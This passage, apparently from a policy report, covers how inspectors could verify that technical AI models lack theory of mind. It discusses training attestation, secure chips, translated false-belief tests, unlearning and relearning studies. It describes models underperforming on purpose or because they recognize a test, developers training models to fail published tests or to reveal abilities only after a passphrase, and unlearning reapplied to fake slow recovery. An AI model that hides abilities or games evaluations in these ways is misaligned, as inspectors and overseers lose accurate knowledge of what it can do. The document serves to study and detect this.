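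Liang and colleagues report the largest model in this group of papers, with 13 billion weights, but they don't prove how it was trained. They consider proving every backward pass impractical for large language models with current techniques. Instead, the developer commits to a set of weights before the auditor chooses some text, then proves what loss those weights achieve on the text without revealing the weights. By adding up benchmarks of the separate operations, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for the 13-billion-weight model. The auditor can be sure that the score belongs to the committed weights and that the developer didn't adjust them after seeing the text, but the proof contains no information about the training data.

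*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes software that developers can wrap around their existing training code. The software sends its certificate to the verifier during training because the certificate is too large to keep on the training machines. An agreement could use this arrangement with any form of proof to prevent developers from preparing a convincing record after training.

### Attestation by secure hardware

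A chip could also sign a record of what it has done, which would avoid both the reruns and the slow proofs. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and hides its contents even from the computer's owner. A chip with this feature can use a secret key stored inside the chip to sign a statement that code with one hash processed data with another hash and produced weights with a third. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's AI chips already offer a version of this, called Confidential Computing.

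The inspector then has to trust the chip. Anyone who extracted its secret key could sign false statements, and Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main security problem for chips that report their own location. They warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, the kind of opponent an international agreement has to consider. A state might also suspect that the manufacturer left a back door in the chip. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any approach, but that countries may first have to replace many insecure chips.

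Another proposal is to attach a secure processor, called a FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), to an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared training run, and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. A tamper-proof enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

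Baker and colleagues describe a version that is a network tap. Training a large model requires many chips that constantly exchange data, so a device that both sides have examined could intercept this traffic and check it against the declared work. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the built-in and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress, and they call for pilot programs and expert teams to try to defeat the designs.

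### Protecting trade secrets

Inspectors who rerun segments need to see the developer's data, code and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to manage training data, predicts that developers will be reluctant to reveal such records for commercial reasons. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer reveals less by publishing only hashes and sharing a segment's documents when the inspector asks for them. But checking the 298 draws in the example above would still reveal about a quarter of the corpus.

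Choi and colleagues suggest protecting the data and weights better by using a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would bring the full data and weights only to this cluster, and the inspector would hold only hashes outside it. The cluster would rerun the chosen segments and release the result. Each side would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the machines, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The cluster would also need hardware that can reproduce the original training, which could be difficult if the developer uses chips of its own design.

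Cryptography could eventually let inspectors audit data that they never see. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An inspector can later ask for the result of any calculation on the hidden data, with a proof that the developer did the calculation correctly. For example, an inspector could ask how many passages a classifier labels as stories about false beliefs. The developer would see the classifier, but too late to remove the passages it detects. The inspector would need a new classifier for the next model, since the developer could use the old one to filter the next corpus. Running a classifier over a trillion tokens would be far too slow at the speeds reported so far, so inspectors would have to check only a sample.

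### What an attested run leaves out

Even an accurate record of a training run doesn't rule out starting weights that can already model humans. Many developers start from a model that someone has already trained, and a technical model built from a general chatbot might keep much of the chatbot's ability to model people. Jia and colleagues therefore require a "chain of trust", in which any trained starting weights need their own valid record, and so on back to randomly initialized weights. Under an agreement on technical models, inspectors would also have to audit the data at every link in the chain, because a record can be valid even if the original model was trained on novels.

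Attestation can confirm that a developer trained on a given set of physics problems, but not that a person wrote them, so it can't rule out subliminal learning from a general chatbot. Baker and colleagues list a model's outputs, along with its training, among the things states would have to verify.

Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives scores and has its weights adjusted in response. The model produces much of its own training data along the way, and a developer can't compute a seed from data that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap for technical models. A system that learned by designing circuits and testing them in a simulator, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing, would do most of its learning this way. An inspector could still rerun segments from the developer's log, but without the seed's protection.

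The developer can also continue training after the inspection. This changes the hash of the weights, so an inspector with access to the model in use can detect it by comparing that model's hash with the attested one. A trusted execution environment could confirm that a data center is running the attested weights. Scher and Thiergart also suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a monitored data center. If a copy has already left, whoever has it could fine-tune it on a few chips that no inspector knows about.

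Finally, the developer may have trained another model in secret. To show that too little computing time is left over for a violation, data centers could keep a register of what their chips have done, which inspectors would verify by rerunning samples of the work. Suppose a center runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 99% of that time, 216,000 chip-hours remain, the same as 300 chips running for a month. That is far too little to pretrain a leading model, but it could be plenty to fine-tune one.

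Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a slow one to the outside, enough to send text to users but not to exchange the updates that large training runs require. Inspectors could enforce this limit without seeing any code. It would make a secret pretraining run much harder, but a single group could still fine-tune a model that fits on it.

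## Testing the model's behavior

Even without a complete training record, an inspector can test the finished model by giving it tasks that require some understanding of people and counting the right answers. The inspector needs only query access and a way to confirm that the declared weights produced the answers.

Researchers have written many such tests, but nearly all are for chatbots that read and write ordinary prose. A technical model may work only in equations, code or molecular sequences, so it may get the story of Sally's sandwich wrong simply because it can't read prose.

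### Translating the tests

For a model that works in code, an inspector could turn a false-belief story into the history of a software project. Ana and Ben share a program in which one function returns a distance in meters. Ana then changes it to return feet. In one version of the history, Ben reviews her change before he starts work, and in the other he starts without having seen it. Both versions end just as Ben begins a line that uses the function, and the model only has to predict the next characters, as it was trained to do.

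The program now needs feet, so a model that knows only about code should expect feet in both versions. A model that keeps track of what Ben knows should expect him to make a mistake in the version where he hasn't seen the change. If M is log p(meters) − log p(feet), using the probabilities the model gives to each continuation, then

score = M(Ben has not seen the change) − M(Ben has seen the change)

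A score near zero suggests that Ben's knowledge makes no difference to the model. Taking the difference also cancels any general preference for meters.

Tests of knowledge about people usually include questions such as what makes someone agree to a request. A model that processes only equations can't answer these, but an inspector can check whether it predicts the mistakes people tend to make. Many students expand (x + 3)² as x² + 9, forgetting the 6x, but hardly any would write x² + 6x + 10. If a model assigns higher probabilities to common mistakes than to rare ones, it may have learned something about students. The inspector would need to test many kinds of mistakes, because x² + 9 might get a higher probability just for being short.

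An inspector can test whether a model predicts human choices using only a record of decisions. Maia-2, for example, predicts human chess moves from the players' ratings and a grid of numbers representing the board, without any text. The same approach could work with circuits that engineers picked from several working designs, or with the molecules that chemists decided to make next. The inspector should compare the model with a program that looks only for good solutions, since such a program can also match many human choices. Leela, a chess engine that didn't learn from human games, matched up to 46% of human moves. The model's margin over that program is the evidence that it has learned something about people.

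Inference about the user is the easiest to translate. The inspector submits the same technical problem twice, once in an expert's style and once in a beginner's, and compares the answers. Karvonen's chess model, which played far below its ability after a series of random moves, would have failed such a test. As a control, a program scrambles the variable names in the expert's version. This makes the code ugly without making its writer look inexperienced, so a model that responds to the writer's apparent skill should answer it differently from the beginner's version.

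Some tests can't be translated into a form the model can read. A protein model, for example, may read only strings of letters that stand for amino acids, and there is no obvious way to write a false-belief story in amino acids. The inspector should record that part of the examination as "not tested" rather than as a failure by the model. A protein model can still pick up human habits. Laboratory workers often attach six histidines to the end of a protein to make it easier to purify, and a model trained on their sequences may come to expect this.

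### Controls for a model that can't read the question

Hu and colleagues describe models as "wrong for the wrong reasons" when they fail a theory-of-mind test for some reason other than lacking theory of mind. In one well-known test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Several language models correctly answered that she would expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, the same models still gave that answer. They may lack theory of mind, or they may not connect "transparent" with being able to see the popcorn. People also did worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models.

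Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what else a test demands, add control conditions to check whether the model can meet those demands, and measure how people perform instead of assuming they would be perfect. For the software test, the inspector could replace Ben with an automatic script that uses a saved setting, which keeps the format and length the same but removes the person.

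| Control without a person | Version with a person | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Very little, because the model may not understand the format |
| Right | Wrong | Some evidence that the capacity is missing or hidden |
| Right | Right | Evidence that the capacity is present |
| Wrong | Right | The test probably has a flaw or allows a shortcut |

The inspector also has to show that the translated test can detect the capacity in a model that has it. If the reference model, which did learn about people, also fails the test, the technical model's failure isn't evidence that it lacks the capacity.

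### What 300 failures can show

Suppose the model gets all of n independent tasks wrong. The 95% upper limit on its true success rate, p, is about 3/n, as it was for clean passages in a data audit. This is the value of p at which the chance of n failures in a row has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 failures the limit is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%.

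This limit applies only to the kind of task the inspector sampled, so 300 failures on stories about moved objects do not show whether the model can flatter a reviewer.

The tasks also have to be independent, and 300 copies of one story with different names are closer to a single trial. Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of tasks written from each template and r is how strongly the results within a template go together. With 10 templates, 30 tasks from each and r = 0.5, the 300 tasks are worth about 19 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 15%. Inspectors therefore learn more from new kinds of problem than from more problems of the same kind.

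Multiple-choice questions weaken the result further. With two options, a model that guesses every time gets about half of them right. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A model that gets 150 out of 300 right could have a true score of up to about 55%, so it might be able to answer about 10% of the questions without guessing. To get a limit of 1% from 300 trials, inspectors need questions that a guess will almost never get right.

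A very low score on two-option questions is suspicious, because blind guessing would produce 20 wrong answers in a row only about once in a million attempts. The model may know the right answers and avoid them, or it may follow a simple rule, such as always naming the place where the object really is. Inspectors can tell which by adding stories in which the character's belief is true. A model following that rule would get those right, while a model avoiding right answers would still get them wrong.

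### Benchmarks that models can pass by shortcuts

High scores can also mislead. Most published theory-of-mind benchmarks consist of stories generated from templates, and a model may learn the patterns of the templates without learning to track beliefs.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained small language models on 3,200 such questions. Their hardest test questions were fourth-order, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?", but the training set went only up to the third order. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the fourth-order score of a model with half a billion weights from 23.8% to 85.8%. The much larger GPT-4o scored 46.2% without this training.

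It would be surprising if such a small model had really learned to follow four layers of belief. As the smaller models improved, they wrote less of the reasoning that was supposed to lead to the answer. A model with 1.5 billion weights cut the length of its responses by 88% while its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues also found that "yes" was the correct answer to 22% of the questions in another benchmark, and "no" to only 4%. They suspect that models can do well on such tests without simulating anyone's mental state.

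Their larger models give some support to the opposite view. A version with 7 billion weights kept writing out who had seen what. When Lu and colleagues gave this reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. Accuracy was still 77.3% after they removed the concluding sentence, which often contained the answer, so the rest of the reasoning evidently held useful information about the characters' beliefs.

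Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether a model of the same size could apply what it learned in training to other tasks. They trained it on different combinations of three benchmarks. One benchmark has questions about conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss what the others said. Training raised accuracy on its false-belief questions from 27% to 91.5%. But when the researchers asked about the same kind of conversation in another format, which required listing the people who knew something, the model scored 40.9%, slightly below its 43% before training. On a benchmark not used in any of the training, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% before training.

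The model also did better on harder questions. After training on the first three orders, it answered 73% of first-order questions correctly and 94% of fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam think it had found patterns in the templates that are easier to exploit in the more complicated stories. These results come from one small model, so they don't show that larger ones rely on shortcuts. Lu and colleagues' trained models did improve on a benchmark they had not been trained on, but its stories about moved objects closely resemble those in the training set.

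An inspector who sees a high score on a published benchmark should therefore run further tests before declaring a breach. If the model also solves new problems in several unrelated formats, it is much less likely to be relying on a shortcut.

The inspector should keep those problems secret. Hu and colleagues warn that companies can train a model's next version on the test questions the last one failed, so that it appears to have gained an ability. A developer who wanted to pass an inspection could instead train a model to fail every published test. Testing a fixed copy of the weights with unpublished problems makes both tactics much harder.

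### Whether GPT-4o has a theory of mind

Another way to expose shortcuts is to ask the same question in two forms. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. In the "ContainerWorld" scenario, a character stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The character has possibly mistaken beliefs about the contents, and likes or dislikes each fruit. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and asked which container the character would open.

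GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that weighed beliefs, desires and effort together, and less well with versions that left out one or more of these. The task was fairly easy, though, because the rule-based model chose the nearby box in 85% of cases.

The researchers then moved the problem to a film festival. The box became a film that starts in 5 minutes, the basket became one that starts in 90, and the fruits became action and romance. Every situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other, so a system with a general understanding of minds should give matching answers. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds was only 0.48. When it inferred the character's beliefs from an action, the correlation was 0.78, but when it inferred desires, the correlation was 0.18. Even within each world, the beliefs and desires GPT-4o used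 to explain an action didn't reliably lead it to predict that action. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its social skill doesn't come from an abstract or consistent theory of mind.

The two worlds may be less alike than they look. Someone might walk 50 steps for an orange but refuse to wait an hour and a half for a romance. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that the change from effort to waiting time explains part of the drop. They also compared GPT-4o with rule-based models instead of with people answering the same questions. GPT-4o's film predictions still fit the full model of human reasoning better than they fit any of the simpler ones. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and it is now far behind the best models.

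The finding would not help GPT-4o's developer much under an agreement that defines theory of mind as successful prediction in new situations. A model that predicts people well in some settings and badly in others has at least part of the forbidden capacity, even if its methods are inconsistent.

### Reasoning models

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which developers encourage by rewarding correct results in fields such as mathematics. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four such models (GPT-5, Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek R1), along with Claude with its reasoning turned off. All five got full marks on simple false-belief stories. These stories are famous, so the researchers also wrote 14 new questions with small changes of the kind that had confused earlier models. Claude earned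 10 of 14 points with reasoning and 7 without.

de Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at using an ability they already had. In one of the new stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there. An inspector who stopped at the first answer would have recorded a failure. Inspectors should therefore let a model reason at length and ask follow-up questions before they count an answer as wrong.

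Other results are what one would expect from a model that recognizes a familiar type of story and applies the usual solution. In one story, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase while its owner is at school. The owner will see the flower as soon as he returns, but every model missed this. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that the question requires the reader to picture the room, which is hard for a language model.

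Benchmark figures that de Haan and colleagues took from Kim and others (2025) raise the same suspicion. On one set of stories, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of those in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 38.5% and 80.5% respectively. A test with only false-belief questions would have given o1-preview a perfect score, even though it often treated well-informed characters as mistaken. The experiments on the newer models were small, with only three stories for each level of the basic test, and de Haan and colleagues acknowledge they can't say how large the effect of reasoning is.

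### A chess model that knows more than it plays

Maia-2 provides unusually direct evidence that a model can know more than its behavior shows. It predicts the moves of chess players at 11 skill levels, from ratings below 1100 to 2000 and above, using the same weights for all of them. When set to a low rating, it makes a novice's mistakes. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model at that setting stops representing important facts about the board, or still represents them but doesn't act on them.

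They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at its lowest skill level but finds the best move at higher ones. They defined 172 chess concepts that a computer can check from the board alone, such as whether a knight is pinned to its king or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. For each concept and each skill level, they trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether the concept was present.

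The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the skill setting. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 levels was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the expert setting were still about 93% accurate when tested at the novice setting. Maia-2 represented a threatened queen about equally well whether or not it was going to move the queen to safety.

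A probe can find information that the model cannot use, so Jiao and colleagues also tried to recover the better moves. They froze the whole network except its output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move and contains 8.2% of the weights. They retrained this layer to pick the move that Maia-2 chose at its highest setting. They did this separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, and tested each retrained layer on held-out positions.

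| Rating Maia-2 was set to imitate | Best moves before | With concept features strengthened | With a retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The middle column comes from another experiment, in which the researchers did not change the weights but strengthened internal features linked to the relevant concept during play. Strengthening random features instead raised the novice score to only 16.3%.

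Jiao and colleagues have two results that count against the idea that the new output layer simply learned to play chess from its training examples. When they trained the layer only on activations from the expert setting, it still found the best move 80% of the time at the novice setting, which it had never seen. And a layer trained for one concept did badly on positions that involved others, usually worse than the original layer. The new layer could only reweight information already in the activations, so the activations at the novice setting must have kept most of the information needed to find a better move.

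The 14.4% and 82.8% figures come only from positions in which Maia-2 fails at a low rating setting and succeeds at a high one, so the researchers knew from the start that it could find the right move. The figures don't describe its play in general. The concepts are simple facts about the current board, and the study didn't test planning several moves ahead. The stable probe results are less surprising because the board enters the network through a part that doesn't receive the rating. The rating only affects how later layers combine the information.

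Jiao and colleagues say that their experiments don't show that language models work the same way, or that weak answers indicate deliberate concealment. Maia-2 contains both weak and strong play because its developers trained it to imitate novices and experts. But a technical model trained on carefully filtered data may have no hidden skill to recover. A model may also underperform because its developer trained it to, or because it recognizes a test.

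Jiao and colleagues suggest that evaluators vary a model's test conditions, such as its instructions and assigned role. For a model that writes code, an inspector could place the same false-belief problem after a page of expert work and after a page of careless work. This might reveal an ability that the model shows only after expert work. The researchers who tested the chess model Maia-2 could turn up its labeled setting for expert play and see the right move, but an inspector who gets 300 wrong answers from a technical model doesn't know whether a better setting exists.

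## Measuring how quickly the missing capacity can be trained in

An inspector who can't find the prompt that brings out a hidden ability can try changing the weights. Retraining the output layer of the chess model Maia-2 recovered most of the good moves it had not been playing. An inspector can try something similar with a technical model by fine-tuning a copy on material about people and recording how much training it needs to pass the tests it failed. Restoring an ability that the developer only suppressed should take a little training, much less than building one the model never had.

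### The steps of a relearning test

The inspector chooses a test and takes the target score from a reference model. The inspector then fine-tunes several copies of the technical model with different settings and scores each copy at regular intervals. The amount of training the fastest copy needs to reach the target score is an estimate of how much training it takes to relearn the capacity. This estimate means little on its own, so the inspector repeats the procedure on a control model known never to have had the capacity.

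Training settings can greatly change the result. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) fine-tuned each model at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and kept the rate that reached the target fastest. At the next higher and lower rates, the models reached the target more slowly or not at all. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found, in toy networks, that recovery also depends on which weights the experimenter allows to change. An inspector who tried only one setting could wrongly conclude that a model lacks the capacity when the setting was poorly chosen.

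The inspector also has to run the fine-tuning on machines that the developer doesn't control. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes a change to the weights that removes knowledge. A company can reapply this change after a customer fine-tunes the model through the company's online service. Reapplying it lowered scores on hazardous biology even in models fine-tuned directly on the removed material. The method is meant to protect against misuse, but a dishonest developer could use it to make relearning look slow.

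*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tests whether relearning can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. The study used two small language models, with 124 million and 596 million weights, and the birth cities of 108 invented people. Some versions of the models never learned the cities of 48 of these people. Others learned all the cities and then went through unlearning that changed only the upper layers, which guaranteed that the lower layers still encoded the answers. Both kinds of model did about equally badly when asked about the 48 people.

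Kaleem then fine-tuned the models on half of the 48 people and tested them on the other half. Since one invented person's birthplace reveals nothing about another's, a large improvement on the second half suggests that the model already had the information. The models with hidden knowledge improved more than the never-taught models, which makes the test useful but far from perfect. For a person picked at random from each kind of model, the chance that the hidden-knowledge model improved more was between 0.65 and 0.80, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one never-taught version of each model, so it isn't clear how much such models vary.

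The same experiments revealed another warning sign without any fine-tuning. The never-taught version of the smaller model gave the correct city an average probability of about one in 8,000, while every version that had gone through unlearning gave it about one in a trillion or less. Lack of knowledge about a person would not explain such a low probability for the true city. An inspector could look for the same pattern in false-belief stories if the developer reveals the model's output probabilities and a suitable control exists.

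### Abilities removed after training

A developer might train a model on everything, including novels and private letters, and then use unlearning to remove what it learned about people. Relearning tests are good at catching this.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to remove biological knowledge that could be misused. On a four-option multiple-choice test, the original model scored 70%, and the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned these models for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. Every method that had left the model generally usable lost more than 30 percentage points of its effect. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the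 score by more than 25 points.

A method called TAR resisted retraining much better, but its models often had difficulty writing fluently, so a developer would gain little from passing an inspection with one.

Fine-tuning also brought out more capability than attacks that changed only the input. On 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, it recovered at least as much as the best of five such attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute tried its own unpublished attacks on the same models, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60. This suggests that an inspector with the weights can get a more cautious estimate of what a model could do than one who can only prompt it.

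Most newer unlearning methods are also vulnerable to fine-tuning. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass of fine-tuning on the removed material made both its own method and a rival less effective. None of the methods in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* withstood 200 steps of fine-tuning. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, even fine-tuning on related but harmless text can restore knowledge that a model seemed to have lost.

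*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning easily reverses most unlearning methods because they change the dominant patterns in a model's activations and leave the minor ones nearly untouched. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning had mainly suppressed the usual form of the answer. The model failed when asked for the name of an invented author, but it usually gave the right name when the researchers supplied the start of the sentence, up to "is". An inspector should therefore fine-tune on material with varied wording, some of which may restore the form of an answer that the model still has.

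A few papers claim more durable removal. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), five passes of relearning raised accuracy from below 40% to about 50% for most methods, but it stayed below 40% for the paper's own method. Chance was 35%. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also reports slower recovery with its method than with the others it tested, though still faster than in a model retrained without the data. Both methods were tested by their own inventors, and stronger fine-tuning might well have restored what was removed. Still, inspectors shouldn't assume that every future method will fail as easily as those of 2025.

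### Filtering biology out of a larger model

Filtering keeps a model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this withstands fine-tuning. As the material to filter, they chose biological knowledge that is related to weapons but mostly harmless in itself, and they trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

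The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two key terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check. A classifier then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

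Each model trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues then measured what it knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored around chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

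The researchers next fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, far more than models treated after training with the best available methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores at all, though it quickly undid the effects of the other methods.

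O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to obtain than compute, and note that their biology material came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. Data would hardly be an obstacle for theory of mind, since anyone can download thousands of novels.

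O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering prevents every kind of unwanted behavior. They found that models other researchers had trained on data with toxic text filtered out were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents. It may not work for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge.

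Theory of mind fits neither category well, because it is an ability to get answers right but requires few precise facts. If the hypothesis is correct, filtering could be considerably less durable for theory of mind than for biology.

### Adding suppression to the filter

Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering more durable by also training the model against the forbidden subject, which was medicine, as in Rathi and Radford's work. They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages, after removing the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. On a labeled sample, this filter caught 99% of medical documents, though more than half of what it removed was not medical.

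After every 50 ordinary training steps, the DETER method adds one step that adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting a batch of the removed medical documents. The next 50 steps repair much of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed, a biomedical database, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

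| Weights in the model | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | Document filter with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, training on about 75,000 words of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, undid document filtering by this measure. The model trained with suppression needed about 20 times as much text. It predicted ordinary text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but answered biology questions somewhat worse than the model trained with filtering alone.

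The advantage of suppression grew with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi don't claim that the trend will continue beyond a billion weights. They also point out that the absolute amounts are small. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data.

### Why the two studies look so different

O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi undid a document filter with 0.10 million tokens. The figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably in large part because the researchers measured different things.

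Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on PubMed text, averaged over every token, including stock phrases that appear in almost any medical paper. A model can lower this loss a good deal by learning the style and common terms. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether their models could answer questions about specific facts.

Glarou and Jaggi's results show that these measures can differ widely. They also recorded the loss on the correct answers to medical exam questions. Before fine-tuning, their filtered model with 521 million weights had a loss 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time fine-tuning had brought it level with the unfiltered model on PubMed text, the gap on the exam questions had grown to 1.54. For the model trained with suppression, the gap on the questions shrank from 5.33 to 2.32, which still left it far behind.

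The filtered models also had to match unfiltered models of different ability. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering had raised the PubMed loss by only 0.21, so there was little to make up. Their unfiltered model trained on about 21 billion tokens and can't have known much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues trained models almost seven times as large on 26 times as much text. By the end, their unfiltered model could answer half the standard biology questions, so a filtered model had more to learn before it could match it.

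The filters and subjects also differed. Medicine overlaps heavily with the biology that Glarou and Jaggi kept, so their filtered models may have needed only a little help to predict medical text. The biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed was a narrower subject than medicine. It is hard to tell how much these differences contributed.

*Deep Ignorance* may have used gentler fine-tuning than *DETER*. Its learning rate was 0.00002, while the fastest rates in *DETER* were mostly 0.001 or 0.002. Rates for different models and training algorithms aren't directly comparable, but with a gap this large, more aggressive settings might have undone the filtering sooner. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks could probably recover more of the missing capability than theirs did.

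Suppose an agreement required relearning to take at least one million tokens. A document-filtered model like Glarou and Jaggi's would fail if the inspector measured its loss on medical papers, but might pass if the test used exam questions. The agreement would therefore have to specify the test, the target and the range of settings as well as the number of tokens.

### What fast and slow recovery can mean

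A model can recover quickly even if its developer hid nothing. The document-filtered models in *DETER* were trained on very little medical text but needed only a novel's worth of text to recover. They had already learned English, biology and the general form of a scientific paper, so they may have had little left to learn for that test.

A model's score can also rise without the model learning anything true. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on false biology documents, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to acquire, but this often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. An inspector who saw only the rising score might wrongly accuse an honest developer.

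Slow recovery is also ambiguous. Glarou and Jaggi found that suppression made their smallest model harder to fine-tune even when its ordinary training included all the medical documents. *UNO* (2025) gives a clearer example. Image generators that had unlearned one kind of handwritten digit regained it more slowly than a model that had never seen it. An inspector who used the never-taught model as the standard would have passed all the unlearned models.

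Relearning speed varies widely between these cases. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that some models recover erased knowledge quickly while others need extensive fine-tuning. Some of Kaleem's unlearned models relearned the cities faster than the never-taught model but more slowly than the models with hidden knowledge. Probes found no more trace of the cities in these unlearned models than in the never-taught model.

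A developer who wanted to cheat might train a model to show its theory of mind only after a passphrase, and to resist fine-tuning otherwise. None of these experiments tested such a model, so it isn't clear whether anyone can build one. If someone can, slow relearning would be very weak evidence that the weights lack the capacity.

### A recovery curve for theory of mind

The experiments above restored either facts, such as birth cities, or familiarity with a technical field. To apply the same method to theory of mind, researchers would need to plot a model's score on new false-belief problems against the amount of fine-tuning, and compare the curve with those of models whose training history they knew.

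Kaleem's design suggests using three models. The first would be trained on ordinary text and have theory of mind. The second would be a copy of the first that its developers had trained to hide this ability. The third would never have had the ability.

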